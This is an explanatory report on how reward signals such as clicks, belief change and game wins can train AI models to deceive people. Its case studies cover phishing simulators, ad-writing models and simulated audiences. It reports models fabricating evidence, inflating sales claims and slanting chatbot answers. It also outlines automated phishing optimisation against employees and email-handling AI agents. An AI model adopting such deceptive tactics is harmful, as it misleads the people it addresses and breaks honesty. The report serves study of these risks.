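# Training AI Models on Success at Deceiving People

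## What it means to reward a model for deceiving people

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, a sales agent or a game player. In much of this training, they score what the model writes and make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. The score often depends on something a computer can check, such as whether a sum is correct. In other cases it depends on a person's reaction, such as whether they click on a message, change their mind after reading it, or rate it highly. A message can get these reactions by being true or useful, but when it gets them by misleading the person, training makes misleading text more likely.

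People in several fields have built systems of this kind or come close. Security firms send employees simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals send while posing as a bank or an employer. Advertisers adjust their text to get more clicks, and AI companies train chatbots on users' ratings. Researchers have trained models to shift political opinions, to win over mock jurors and to hide their identity in parlour games. A model trained this way could learn a general skill at manipulating people, or a trick that works on only one audience.

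### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts ways of influencing people into nested categories. Persuasion is the widest and includes any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. The person being influenced is the target. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or degrading the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. Rational persuasion, in the paper's terms, supplies facts and reasons and leaves the target free to weigh them. For example, a charity persuades rationally when it shows a donor its accounts, manipulates when it plays on the donor's guilt until the donor stops thinking, and deceives when it asks the donor to help victims of a famine it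 invented.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the line slightly differently, at influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. The two criteria mostly cover the same cases, but a donor can be fully aware of a guilt trip and still give in to it.

Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, a word that fits people better than it fits a model in training. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, avoid this problem with a functional definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a test from Ward and colleagues that looks at the sender's behaviour. A system counts as believing a claim if it acts differently depending on whether the claim is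 true, and it deceives when it promotes a claim without acting as though the claim were true. Neither definition requires a lie. A seller can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that nobody has ever complained about damp in a house where nobody has ever lived. For training, the functional definition is the useful one because the reward depends on what the target does, not on intention.

Fabrication means presenting a claim as fact without support in the evidence the model was given, whether or not the model recognises this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to argue criminal cases from a fixed list of evidence. It calls a fabrication "deception" only if the model can recognise that the claim is unsupported, and hallucination otherwise. The models produced both, and in either case the target ends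 up with the same false belief and the model gets the same reward.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that the process of manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because it disrespects a person's judgement, and that the outcome may do further damage when it succeeds. They therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

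### How a reward changes a model

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example replies and train the model to imitate them. A model trained on con artists' messages will learn to write similar ones, but the training doesn't measure whether those messages deceive anyone.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out many replies, each reply receives a number (the reward), and the procedure adjusts the model so that replies with higher rewards become more likely. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to hidden-role games such as Werewolves, in which some players conceal which side they are on. The model plays each starting position eight times. If it wins three of the eight games, everything it did in those three becomes more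 likely and everything it did in the other five becomes less likely. A lie in a winning game therefore becomes more likely even if it had no influence on the result, and the procedure needs many games to separate the moves that help from those that just happened to occur in winning games.

When the reward has to come from people, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on past human reactions to predict the reward for a new message. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores such that the probability of someone preferring the first reply is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. If the first score is higher by 1, that probability is about 73%. Because the scores are estimates, a model trained only to maximize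 them may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Best-of-n selection uses the same scores without further training the model that writes the replies. The system generates several replies, say sixteen, and sends the one the reward model scores highest.

### Which signals reward deception

Training signals differ in how much of their reward a model can earn honestly. They are listed below from the most direct reward for deception to the least direct.

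1. A confirmed false belief. The rules of a game, or a question to the target, establish that the target has got something wrong, and the reward depends on it. The hidden side in Werewolves wins by keeping the other players mistaken about who is who. Honest success earns nothing, because there is no such thing.
2. A click on a fake message. A phishing simulation is false by design, so a click nearly always means that someone took it for real. A few people click out of curiosity. A message that announced itself as a test would earn next to nothing.
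3. A measured change of belief. Wei and colleagues reward their model with the target's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Honest success pays here. Across 8,800 of their conversations, logical appeals went with larger shifts, and so did misrepresentation and invented evidence.
4. A click on an advertisement. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, an ad-writing model trained with a reward model built from click-through rates (the click-through rate is the share of people shown a message who click on it). An accurate advertisement for something people want earns clicks. An exaggerated one can earn them too, since the click comes before the customer has seen the product.
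5. A rater's or user's approval. Here the person is judging the reply itself, and honest work earns reward most of the time. Deception pays where the person cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, or prefers flattery.

The order of the third and fourth places is arguable. Belief change ranks higher because deception acts on beliefs, while someone may click on an advertisement because they like the picture. A low place on the list also doesn't guarantee honest results.

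### An illustration: a two-point edge

The numbers in this example are invented. A model's accurate messages succeed with 10% of people and its misleading messages with 12%. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.10 for an accurate message and 0.12 for a misleading one. Before training, 95% of the model's messages are accurate and 5% are misleading.

Training now maximises the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. A small β makes drifting cheap. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that this trade-off has exactly one best solution:

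new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means that we compute the right-hand side for each kind of message, then rescale the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.01, the odds of a misleading message start at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and grow by a factor of exp(0.02/0.01), or about 7.4, to 0.39. This raises the share of misleading messages from 5% to 28%. Halving β squares the factor, to about 55, and the share becomes 74%.

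| β | Misleading share | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10.1% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 10.3% |
| 0.01 | 28% | 10.6% |
| 0.005 | 74% | 11.5% |

The misleading share grew even though no one asked for deception, because misleading messages succeeded slightly more often. A team that tracks only success would see just the right-hand column, which at β = 0.01 has risen by half a percentage point while the misleading share has risen more than fivefold. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so success rates of 80% and 82% would give the same shares. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. If the reward model always scores misleading messages higher, the untrained model's best of sixteen will be misleading 56% of the time, because that is how often sixteen tries include at least one misleading message.

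The formula raises the share of whichever message earns more reward, whether that message is accurate or misleading. If the accurate message has the two-point edge and β = 0.01, the misleading share falls from 5% to under 1%. Whether training favors deception therefore depends on which tactic works better on the particular target, which is an empirical question. The formula also describes an optimum, which a real training run may never reach. The effect of a given β also depends on how rewards are scaled. He and colleagues set theirs at 0.02 but first rescale their rewards, so their setting has no direct counterpart in the table.

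### Why most targets are simulated

Training has to detect an advantage before it can amplify it, and a difference of two percentage points is hard to detect in noisy human behaviour. By the usual rules for sizing a trial, telling 12% from 10% takes roughly 3,800 people for each kind of message. Reinforcement learning needs even more data. The main run by He and colleagues used 51,840 complete games (36 starting positions, each played eight times in each of 180 rounds of updates), with another language model playing the opponents.

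Collecting that many human reactions is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 to more than $10, and that of one AI judgement at less than a cent. At those prices, 51,840 judgements would cost at least about $52,000 from people and less than $520 from a model, and a person needs far longer to play a game or hold a conversation than to give a preference. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract for preference data. Collection is also slow. He describes a typical contract as running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The model may have changed by then, and reactions to its recent output are the most useful. Researchers also cannot ethically justify causing real harm to participants, as Akbulut and colleagues note, which further limits the reactions they can collect.

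Companies with a live product avoid much of this because their customers click and rate as they use it. Most other experiments save on human feedback by using a simulated target, a language model that plays the voter, juror or customer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback is consistent and biased. If a certain turn of phrase sways a simulated juror, it will do so in conversation after conversation, and reinforcement learning picks up that kind of regularity. The same phrase may not sway human jurors.

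### Three senses of transfer

People who worry that a model has "learned to manipulate" may mean any of three things. The first is transfer across targets, where a learned tactic also works on people or models that were not in training. The second is transfer across tasks, where the tactic appears or works in a situation that was not in training. The third is spread to other traits, where training on one kind of deception makes the model less honest or less safe in general.

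The results of He and colleagues show that a model's gains can transfer to new tasks without transferring to new targets. Reinforcement learning raised their model's win rate on three games it had never trained on from 40% to 54%, against the opponent it had trained against. When the model played the hidden side, where winning depends on concealment, its win rate against that same opponent rose from 52% to 74% across all six games. Against a language model it had never played, its win rate on the hidden side was 37.5% both before and after reinforcement learning.

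In work by Wei and colleagues, a plainly bad tactic transferred across tasks. Models trained as prosecutors also invented more facts when selling a house or giving nutrition advice. This does not establish that inventing facts works in those settings, let alone that it would work on people.

Evidence that deception spreads beyond persuasion and games has to come from other kinds of tasks. He et al. look for it with AI-LieDar, a set of assistant conversations in which the model has an incentive to hide bad news from the user.

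## Phishing simulators scored by how many employees click

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails with harmless links and record who clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes this as a common industry practice. Employers often combine it with "embedded training", in which employees who click are taken to a page about how to recognise phishing. Staff may know that such tests happen, but not which emails are tests.

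When an AI writes the phishing messages, the click rate becomes its score for fooling people. The targets are real employees, but the measure is still imperfect. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing simulations and training, records whether each employee reports the message, clicks the link, or does neither. An employee who does neither may have seen through the message or may never have opened it.

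### Hoxhunt's trials

The best-known figures come from Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). Hoxhunt sells the AI agent it tested, so it has an interest in the result. In 2023 it gave the same prompt to ChatGPT and to its red teams, the specialists who write its simulated attacks, and the red teams' messages drew more clicks. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* mentions a similar IBM test from that year, in which 14% of recipients clicked on the human-written message and 11% on the AI-written one.

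For the later rounds, Hoxhunt built an agent, codenamed JKR, that received details such as each user's role and country. The agent wrote new messages meant to make a click as likely as possible, and it also improved messages that people had written. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 of the agent's messages in each of the November 2024 and March 2025 rounds. In November the agent did better than the red teams against novices but worse against users with more than six months of training. By March it did at least as well as the red teams at every skill level.

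Whether this counts as training a model on successful deception depends on what happened between rounds. Hoxhunt describes a process called "Evolves", which involved "refining the AI's model and prompts over time". Refining the model could mean adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that training changes, or switching to a newer model. Hoxhunt doesn't specify which, and it doesn't describe any mechanism that feeds clicks back automatically. According to its product page, *Fight AI with AI*, the agent draws on the techniques that worked best on human targets. Clicks have therefore shaped the messages, but possibly only because staff looked at the results and rewrote the prompts.

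Instructing a model to maximise clicks makes use of what it already knows about persuasion, while rewarding it for clicks can teach it something new. Hoxhunt has the data to create such a reward. Its 70,000 messages had a click rate of 2.78%, or about 1,950 clicks, and a developer could train a reward model on these results. Unlike the trial, the commercial product adjusts the difficulty to each employee's training history instead of always maximising clicks.

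### From "31% worse" to "24% better"

| Share of recipients who clicked | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written messages | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human-written messages | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI relative to human | −31% | −9% | +24% |

The bottom row comes from dividing the AI's rate by the human rate at each date. In 2023 that gives 2.9/4.2, or 0.69, which is 31% below parity. In March 2025 it gives 2.78/2.25, or 1.24, which is 24% above. (Hoxhunt reports −10% for November 2024, probably from unrounded rates.) Over the whole period the AI's rate fell slightly, while the human rate almost halved. If the AI's rate had stayed at 2.9%, the AI would have finished 29% ahead. Hoxhunt's headline figure of a 55% improvement is the difference in percentage points between −31 and +24, not a 55% rise in any click rate.

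In *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing*, Osterman Research looked at the absolute rates and read the fall from 4.2% to 2.25% as a sign that people had become almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing. All of these people used Hoxhunt's training, which may explain the improvement, but so may familiarity with the tests. Hoxhunt warns that employees learn to recognise a test when a programme keeps reusing a small library of templates. If the red teams' messages came from such a library, their click rate would have fallen over time even if the AI's freshly written messages had not improved.

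Hoxhunt considers the absolute rates less informative than the relative ones, because it replaced simple ChatGPT prompts with an agent after 2023. This is a good reason not to compare 2.9% with 2.78%, but it also undermines the 55% figure, which uses the 2023 test as its baseline.

The last two rounds make a better comparison because Hoxhunt used the agent in both. From the first to the second, the AI's rate rose by about a third and the human rate barely moved. If users had become less careful, both rates should have risen. The AI's lead in March is also unlikely to be chance if the human-written sample was large. By standard sample-size calculations, distinguishing a rate of 2.78% from one of 2.25% takes roughly 14,000 recipients for each kind of message. Hoxhunt far exceeded that number for the AI's messages but doesn't report how many people received human-written ones.

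So the agent probably got better at drawing clicks from Hoxhunt's customers. The cause could be a newer language model, better prompts, or a different mix of new messages and improved human drafts. Hoxhunt doesn't report assigning recipients to the two kinds of message at random, so differences between the recipients could also have contributed. Osterman Research wrote that the next measurement would be the most interesting. Hoxhunt has since announced that its agents beat red teams again in 2026, but the announcement includes no click rates.

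### High click rates without training on clicks

A general-purpose model can draw many clicks without such training. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient.) The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know the researchers would track their clicks. The share of each group that clicked was 12% for a generic scam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and sometimes edited.

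Heiding and colleagues designed their tool so that recorded clicks would improve the prompts and eventually the model. In the experiment, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model that the team had not retrained, generated the emails from instructions that people had written and tested. A high click rate therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on clicks. The team lists fine-tuning a model for phishing as future work.

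The equal scores of experts and AI are weaker evidence of equal skill than they appear. With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 71%. A formatting error also altered the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those 11 emails clicked. By subtraction, about 5 of the other 13 recipients (38%) clicked. The AI also tailored each email to one person, while the experts wrote for a wide range of research interests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from that of personalisation.

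*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested about 7,700 university employees, who had received a general warning but had not individually consented. About 4% clicked on generic messages, whether a person or a model had written them. When a model and a researcher each personalised messages using the same information, 10.0% of recipients clicked on the model's messages and 24.2% on the researcher's. Only 99 people received the researcher's personalised messages, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

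Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own hardware, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what stronger models could do. They fine-tuned the model that wrote the emails on invented profiles and matching messages from GPT-4o, a larger model. This supervised fine-tuning taught the model to produce well-structured emails and used no click data. The remaining gap between 10.0% and 24.2% gives some idea of how much such a model could still gain from click data or any other improvement.

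### Strategies evolved against a simulated victim

Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, built an automatic loop, but with a simulated target. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, played both attacker and victim. The attacker started with 15 written strategies and produced three messages from each. The victim rated how likely it was to click on each message, from 1 to 10. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then kept the three best strategies, combined pairs to make nine more, and altered others to make the last three. It chose these parent strategies at random, with a probability proportional to 1.4^v, where v is a strategy's average rating. A strategy rated 7.0 was about 2.2 times as likely to become a parent as one rated 4.6.

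Over 30 rounds, the median strategy's rating rose from about 4.6 to 7.0. The model's weights never changed, so everything the system learned was in the text of the strategies. The loop needed only 1,350 ratings, which would be a tiny sample in a field trial with a click rate of 2%. When the victim had official British advice on spotting scams, the ratings rose more slowly, and the strategies shifted away from the warning signs it described.

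There are good reasons to doubt that these strategies would work on people. The same model wrote and judged the messages, so the search may have found wording that Llama in particular rates highly. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that part of one evolved strategy may have no clear meaning, and that the effect on real people is uncertain. It is also not clear that the victim was deceived. Every message linked to an invented product page at Amazon's genuine web address, so a high rating may show only that the victim would follow a shopping tip.

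*AgentPhishing* (2026) describes a related search targeting AI agents that handle email. It also edits written instructions rather than changing the weights. The researchers first optimise instructions for a particular target, then analyse the resulting emails to write a universal set. The second step is meant to produce instructions that transfer from one AI agent to another, not to people.

### Whether the tests protect employees

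Companies justify fooling their staff by saying it makes them harder to fool later. Large field studies give this limited support. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial that sent more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. They concluded that the training offered limited value, and heise online reported the benefit under the title *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. One reason may be that few people read the training material. According to HR Dive, about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on it, and a third closed the page without engaging with it. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) found similarly poor results among 12,511 people at a financial technology firm.

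Clicking on a test may even make the next click more likely. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Much of this gap exists because some people are consistently more likely to click than others. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that a click and the training page that followed raised the chance of another click by 1.4 percentage points. A second method, which also adjusted for each employee's changing record of clicks and reports, gave an estimate of 7.1 points. The researchers expect the true effect to lie between the two.

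Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so there was no untrained group of clickers for comparison, and this result doesn't show that the page did the harm. The page's design did seem to matter, since the effect almost disappeared after pages that combined an emotional or rule-of-thumb framing with encouragement to report suspicious messages. But each page belonged to a particular campaign, so other features of those campaigns may explain part of the difference.

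Hydari and colleagues also found that susceptibility was partly specific to the kind of message. Clicking on one message raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points if the two shared no persuasive cues, and by about 11 points if their cues were identical. A model rewarded for clicks in one workforce could therefore score well by learning which cues work on those employees, without becoming better at deceiving anyone else.

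Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) gives far more positive results, with 87% fewer malicious clicks after organisations move from conventional training to a programme like Hoxhunt's, which sends a simulation every ten days and adapts to the employee. This is the vendor's own before-and-after comparison, without a randomised control group. The trial by Ho and colleagues doesn't refute it, however, because they tested more conventional training. Osterman Research suggested repeating Hoxhunt's experiment on people who had received conventional training, which would also show whether the AI's lead over human writers holds outside Hoxhunt's own customers.

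## Advertising text trained on clicks and sales

Advertising platforms collect far more clicks than Hoxhunt, and several train models directly on the results. A rising click-through rate doesn't show whether the text has become clearer or more misleading, because accurate advertisements can earn clicks too. To find out, researchers need both real people's reactions and a check on what the text claims. Meta's study of AdLlama measured real reactions but didn't check the advertisements' claims. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) checked the claims but trained its models on simulated audiences.

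### How Meta trained AdLlama

Meta offers advertisers a feature in which a language model suggests variations on their text, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run. The first model, released in November 2023, learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate example rewrites. A later model, AdLlama, goes through a further stage of training, which *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes.

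1. Meta collected comparisons from the past. Advertisers had long used another of its tools to test several of their own texts for one ad, with the same picture and the same target audience. Any difference in clicks within such a test comes from the text or from chance. Meta kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, each with a more-clicked and a less-clicked text.
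2. It trained a reward model to give the more-clicked text the higher score. On new pairs, this model picked the right text about 57% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.
3. It used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model in training was a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights, which had already learned to imitate ads. Besides the usual penalty for drift, Meta added one for length, because the model tended to write text that was too long.

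Most advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, but purchases are much rarer, which makes them a much noisier signal. If 2,000 people see an ad, 3% click, and one in thirty of those buys something, the ad gets 60 clicks but only two purchases. A text that got three purchases might just have been lucky. Clicks are noisy too. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained models on click results from an Alibaba shopping platform. A model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500.

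AdLlama learned only from clicks on ads that people had written. When its text differed from those ads, the reward model had to extrapolate. With too much training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Meta therefore used a small round of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to pick an earlier version.

### The live test

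From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama or to the model trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for differences such as past click-through rate and budget, the AdLlama group's click-through rate was 6.7% higher, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 0.6% to 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

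Some of the gain with AdLlama could come from giving Meta's delivery system more variations to choose from, rather than from better text. Advertisers with AdLlama ran more variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8) for about the same number of ads, and the system favours the variations that perform best.

Meta did not measure misleading claims, complaints, or purchases after the click. Its researchers list creativity, tone and ad variety as topics for future work, but not accuracy. The training checks guarded against garbled text, which leaves advertisers as the main safeguard against false claims. They know their products and can reject or edit suggestions, but they also profit from clicks. They used more of AdLlama's suggestions than of the older model's, which could mean the suggestions were better or just more enticing.

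In slides from 2026, the Yale researcher K. Sudhir reports that a model fine-tuned on headline tests from the website Upworthy learned to write in a clickbait style. Clickbait often gets clicks by promising more than the article delivers, though it isn't always false.

### Three simulated markets

El and Zou had their models write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

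El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", the model writes two messages and learns to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred. "Text feedback" does the same and also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of the messages. Both methods are simpler than reinforcement learning, but like it, they make the model more likely to write winning messages.

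A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged the results by answering set questions. For sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive trade practices. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as silicone although the description didn't mention the material. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source, such as a death toll of 80 when the article had 78. GPT-4o also checked speeches for populist language and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

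In the study's best-known results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

### The rates behind the percentages

Each gain is the number of percentage points by which a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, not growth in sales or votes. The harms are relative increases in rates that were mostly low before training. Two of the pairs combine results from different models or methods. The 6.3% gain for sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which had only 5.7% more deceptive marketing, while the 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The election pair combines a win rate for Llama with a disinformation rate for Qwen. The table below pairs each gain with the harm from the same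 model and method.

| Harm | Model and method | Win rate | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
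| Social media disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is weak. Out of 1,024 pitches, the number judged deceptive rose from about 23 before training to about 27 after. GPT-4o judged each set three times, and in two rounds it found the same rate before and after training. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence. The number judged deceptive rose from about 17 to 49, and the increase appeared in every round.

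Misbehaviour declined in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and harm. Both involved Llama, whose posts contained less disinformation after training by either method, even though they won more often. When El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and city or country), misbehaviour declined in 7 of the 20 combinations, and election disinformation showed no average change. Deceptive marketing and populist language still rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. The tactics that training favoured therefore depended partly on the audience, although the same language model played both audiences.

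The increases occurred even though all the models were instructed to stay faithful to the source. El and Zou didn't test the models without those instructions, so the instructions may still have reduced the problem. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

### Whether the misleading messages won

Deception of the kind GPT-4o detected can explain only a small part of the sales gain. GPT-4o judged 2.6% of Llama's pitches deceptive. If all of those had won and the rest had won half the time, Llama's win rate would have been 51.3%, but it was 55.9%. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives 52.4%, compared with an actual 57.5%. The rest of the gain must come from something else, such as a more appealing style or exaggeration that GPT-4o did not flag.

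The judge, GPT-4o, could have missed many false claims, because a false claim without a number doesn't count as disinformation. A true figure that the model learned elsewhere also counts as disinformation. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on 20 examples for each question. The labels agreed on 18 of the 20 for four questions, and on 16 for encouragement of dangerous acts. Samples this small can't rule out an error rate of a few percent, which is as large as most of the changes in the table.

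El and Zou acknowledge that a language model used as a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style. The same objection applies to the simulated juror used by Wei and colleagues. To address it, El and Zou showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent although only 38 people made them, so it overstates the certainty. The result is still good evidence that, for sales pitches, training on a simulated audience transfers to real people.

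This result isn't evidence that the deception transferred, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been deceptive. The participants also had no product to inspect, so an invented detail carried no penalty. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might produce less misbehaviour, because people can use outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

Two studies bear on the wider claim that commercial pressure makes models deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer-service agents trained to favour the business over the customer, for example by offering store credit to someone entitled to a card refund. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning changed the deception rate by only two percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. A longer run might have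 had more effect. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Most of their misaligned messages contained false factual claims, and an agent was more likely to send a misaligned message when its stock was low or after receiving one. These agents were not specially trained to win, so competition may bring out some deception without such training.

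### Baidu's reward for conversions

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, used reinforcement learning on predicted conversions to train an ad-writing model at Baidu, the Chinese search company. A conversion means that someone who sees the ad clicks on it and then does what the advertiser wants, such as making a purchase. This is a stricter test than a click, though it is counted before the buyer receives the product. The system also rewards correct and relevant text and penalises risky content, including exaggerated or misleading claims.

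Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and measured each model after 150 steps of training. The content score in the table combines correctness, relevance and risk, and a higher score is better.

| Rewards in use | Predicted conversion rate | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Plus variety of wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
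| Plus correctness, relevance and risk | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.939 |

When the researchers rewarded conversions without rewarding good content, the predicted conversion rate more than tripled and the content score fell by a quarter. Adding the content rewards raised the score above its original level but lost most of the predicted gain. The full system has the same rewards as the row above it, but applies some of them to individual words. One explanation is that inaccurate or risky text actually sells better. But the conversion rates are a model's predictions, and the second system may have learned to exploit that model's errors. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that the rewards compete, which slows progress on each. The content score also doesn't distinguish false claims from irrelevant ones.

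Wang and colleagues report live results only for the full system and its predecessors, so their results don't show whether the second system's text worked on people. The full system's conversion rate was 9.19% higher than that of Baidu's older production model. Its text also passed the platform's automated compliance screening 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the older model and 83% for a fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning. A company that trains for sales can therefore break fewer advertising rules than before if it also rewards compliance.

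### Other systems that learn from live results

Chen and colleagues used AI to write five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them to real shoppers alongside the human-written titles for two weeks. They then trained their model to prefer the titles that had outperformed the human-written ones, giving more weight to large and repeatable gains. Titles from a model given only a simple prompt drew 9.8% fewer clicks than human-written titles, while the trained model's titles drew 4.8% more. The trained model has been in use since late 2024, with a gain of 1.1% across the whole platform. Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but their examples suggest that a model can gain clicks honestly, by writing titles that are shorter and easier to read than the human-written ones, which were often strings of keywords.

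Meta has since tried a method that leaves the writing model unchanged. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank messages, using past experiments as training data. A general-purpose language model writes five versions of a message, receives their ranking, and writes five more. After human review, the best candidates go into a live test that gradually shifts traffic towards the messages that perform best. The same kind of test can select manipulative page designs.

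In a promotional email campaign with 5.1 million recipients, the best AI message had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. However, the test included 40 AI messages and only 10 human ones. AI messages took all of the top six places, which would happen about 24% of the time with those numbers even if they were no better on average. The message that the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd of 50, so the live audience picked the winner. The prompts specified better performance on the chosen metric and did not mention accuracy, which left accuracy to the human reviewers. Lee and colleagues do not report conversions.

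More recently, this kind of training has been applied to advertising inside chatbot conversations. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to work advertisements into its answers, using clicks predicted from simulated users' reactions. The paper notes that the reward could also cover credibility and hallucination, but its experiments left these out.

A chatbot can also slant its answers without inventing anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers gave chatbots instructions, but no special training, to promote sponsored books. The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and attached caveats and warnings mostly to the other books. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. A check for invented facts, like the one El and Zou applied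 to numbers, would miss most of this slant.

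## Dark patterns found by testing on users

Companies run live tests on page designs as well as advertising text. In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, and the company keeps the version that gets more sign-ups or sales. The winner may be a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they did not intend or would not make if informed. Common examples are a pre-ticked box, a fee that appears only at the last step, and a cancel button that is hard to find.

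### How an A/B test selects deception

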